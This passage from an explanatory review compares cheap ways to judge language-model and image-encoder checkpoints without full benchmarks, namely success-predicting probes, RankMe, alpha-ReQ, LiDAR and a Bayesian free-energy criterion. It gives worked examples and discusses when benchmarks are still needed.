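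The researchers suggest that developers could train the probe on the benchmark's own questions, since it only needs to work on new checkpoints. This would shorten preparation, but the probe could memorize how hard each question was and keep predicting the old scores.

### How much time a probe saves

For the base model, a probe evaluation took about 3 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for the benchmarks. The time saved has to make up for the time spent collecting labels and training the probe.

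| Version of OLMo-3 | Preparation | Speed-up per evaluation | Evaluations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.4 hours | 16 times | About 12 |
| Instruction-following | 38.1 hours | 61 times | 11 |
| Reasoning | 114.6 hours | 232 times | 9 |

A simpler way to save time is to run the benchmark on a random sample of questions. The researchers estimated that, over 50 planned evaluations, a 2% sample would take about as much time as the probe. The probe's error was smaller overall, and on MMLU it was 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 for the sample. A 2% sample of a small benchmark also contains very few questions, such as about three of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. But a sample measures the current model's answers, so it can't go out of date as a probe can.

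Three Huawei employees co-wrote the paper, but its experiments use public checkpoints rather than a production run. Meta's researchers tracked probes while training DINOv3, but not probes that predict success.

### Effective rank

Some measures need neither labels nor a trained probe. They are most common for image encoders that learn without labels, which can fail by producing representations that vary in only a few directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, count the directions with a formula for effective rank:

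RankMe = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ σ_j

The σ_k are the singular values of a matrix with one representation per row. Each measures how far the representations spread in one direction.

Suppose four pictures have the representations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The singular values are √18 = 4.24 and √2 = 1.41, and dividing each by their total gives p = 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy −Σ p_k ln p_k is 0.216 + 0.347 = 0.562, so the effective rank is e^0.562, or 1.75. The effective rank would be 2 if the pictures spread equally in both directions and 1 if they all lay on one line through the origin.

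A linear probe can't create directions that the representations lack, so a very low rank limits its accuracy. Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe, a measure of effective rank, on 110 encoders trained with five methods. Choosing the training settings that gave the highest effective rank led to ImageNet accuracy within half a point, on average, of choosing them with labels. They caution that a high rank is necessary for good accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, and that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same method.

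RankMe is less reliable across a more varied set of models. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 image models on six datasets. Across all models, the rank correlation between RankMe and the accuracy of a linear classifier was between 0.09 and 0.46. Within each of four types of network, the correlation was significantly positive in 23 of 24 combinations of network type and dataset. But when RankMe was divided by the number of dimensions in the representation, the correlation was significantly positive in only one. Much of RankMe's correlation with accuracy may therefore come from models with more dimensions being more accurate. This can't explain a trend within one training run, where the number of dimensions stays the same.

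In language models, effective rank both rises and falls as the model improves. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured it across the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. It fell sharply at the start, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on trivia questions improved mostly during the final contraction, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest rank would have missed much of that improvement.

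They also found that the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the most useful. Removing the ten highest-variance directions from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%.

### The decay of the spectrum

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, proposed a related measure to avoid the cost of labels and repeated probe training. The eigenvalues of the representations' covariance matrix give the variance in each direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, they often roughly follow

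λ_i ∝ i^(−α).

To estimate α, researchers plot the eigenvalues against their rank on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and reverse the sign of its slope. If α is 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and the tenth direction has one tenth. A larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The theory behind the measure favours values near 1.

Garrido and colleagues found that α-ReQ could match labels when choosing some training settings but failed badly on others. When they used it to choose the learning rate for an encoder method called VICReg, the selected model was 36.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 59.7% for the model selected by RankMe or by labels. (They measured this on the output of the projector, an extra part of the network that researchers discard after training.)

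Arputharaj and colleagues found that the estimate of α depends on which eigenvalues the line is fitted to. They fitted it from the tenth eigenvalue to the one 90% of the way down the list. Among models with α below 1, accuracy fell as α approached 1 on three of the datasets, when it should have risen.

### LiDAR

Effective rank counts every direction in which representations vary, even if the variation is irrelevant. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to count only the directions that help an encoder with its training task, such as recognizing that two altered images came from the same picture.

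1. Take a set of pictures, such as 1,000, and make 50 altered versions of each.
2. Compute the covariance between the pictures' average representations, Σ_b, and the covariance among versions of the same picture, Σ_w.
3. Calculate Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2), which compares the two.
4. Apply the effective-rank formula to the eigenvalues of the result.

Suppose different pictures have a variance of 4 in each of two directions, while versions of the same picture have variances of 1 and 4 in those directions. The eigenvalues are 4/1 = 4 and 4/4 = 1. LiDAR is 1.65 instead of 2 because the second direction is less useful for telling pictures apart.

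On encoders trained with I-JEPA, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with linear-probe accuracy was 0.82 for LiDAR and 0.58 for RankMe. On encoders trained with SimCLR, it was 0.82 and 0.50. Part of LiDAR's advantage over RankMe on I-JEPA came from using altered images, since RankMe reached 0.75 when it used them too. When the researchers varied all the training settings at random, this version of RankMe slightly outperformed LiDAR.

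LiDAR also tracked probe accuracy better than RankMe within I-JEPA training runs, where RankMe often peaked long before accuracy did. However, LiDAR's correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative for VICReg models with long output vectors. LiDAR scores also depend on how each method alters images, so they are hard to compare across methods.

### Missing a known decline

Training loss and RankMe can fail to detect a checkpoint that has become worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small encoders on artificial images generated from three known factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, linear probes for those factors suddenly became less accurate and never fully recovered. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

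Kakati tracked eleven measures that need no labels, including the loss, across a larger set of runs. After the decline, eight of them were better for the damaged encoders than for those that had not declined. The best alarm based on any of these measures detected 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs. Choosing a checkpoint by loss, RankMe or LiDAR typically lost 0.21 in R², no better than taking the last checkpoint. Choosing by α-ReQ usually gave an earlier and better checkpoint in runs with a decline, but it also gave early checkpoints in runs without one, where waiting would have been better.

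The experiment used one image generator and a simplified training method, and encoders trained to fill in hidden patches did not decline, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Its results fit those of Dai and colleagues, who found that on natural images, measures computed from whole-image representations were negatively related to performance on dense tasks.

### A Bayesian criterion for fine-tuning

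Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, ask which checkpoint will do best after fine-tuning. Their idea is that a good starting point has many settings of the weights nearby that work well on the new task. They measure this with free energy, where lower is better. For m fine-tuning examples, it is approximately

F ≈ m · K + λ · ln m.

K is the lowest loss on the new task near the checkpoint, and λ measures the model's complexity there. Suppose checkpoint A has K = 0.10 and λ = 40, while B has K = 0.15 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, F is 376 for A and 357 for B, and the lower F makes B the better choice despite its higher loss. With 10,000 examples, F is 1,368 for A and 1,776 for B, so A is better.

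Developers often don't know the new task in advance. Munn and Wei prove that, under certain conditions, free energy on the pretraining data limits free energy on the new task. One condition is that the pretraining data cover the kinds of examples in the new task. Munn and Wei estimate free energy by sampling many settings of the weights near the checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and averaging the pretraining loss over them.

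The free energy criterion was tested on ResNet-18, a small image network, pretrained on 64 classes of pictures and fine-tuned on 20 others. The correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 with all the fine-tuning data and −0.89 with five pictures per class. For the best alternative measure, the correlations were −0.77 and −0.44. Models that differed after fine-tuning often had similar pretraining loss at the end of pretraining.

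These results come from fully trained networks with different training settings, so they don't show that free energy can find the best checkpoint within one run. Sampling weights is also still difficult for models with billions of parameters.

### Which decisions still need the benchmark

Developers can check a long run more often with a success-predicting probe than with benchmarks, and a sudden drop in the probe's average prediction is a good reason to run the benchmarks. A steady prediction is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the probe missed most of the damage in the noise test. Developers can limit the risk of missing damage by running the benchmarks at regular intervals and retraining the probe on the results.

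RankMe and LiDAR can help discard poor training settings for image encoders when labels are scarce, as long as all the runs use the same method. They are less suited to deciding when to stop a run, for which even a small labelled probe on the intended task is safer.

Developers still need to run the benchmark to choose which language model checkpoint to release or to measure the effect of a change in training data. The scores they are comparing may differ by only a point or two, which is about the size of the probe's error on MMLU. If they plan to fine-tune the model, they also need to fine-tune the leading checkpoints and test the results.
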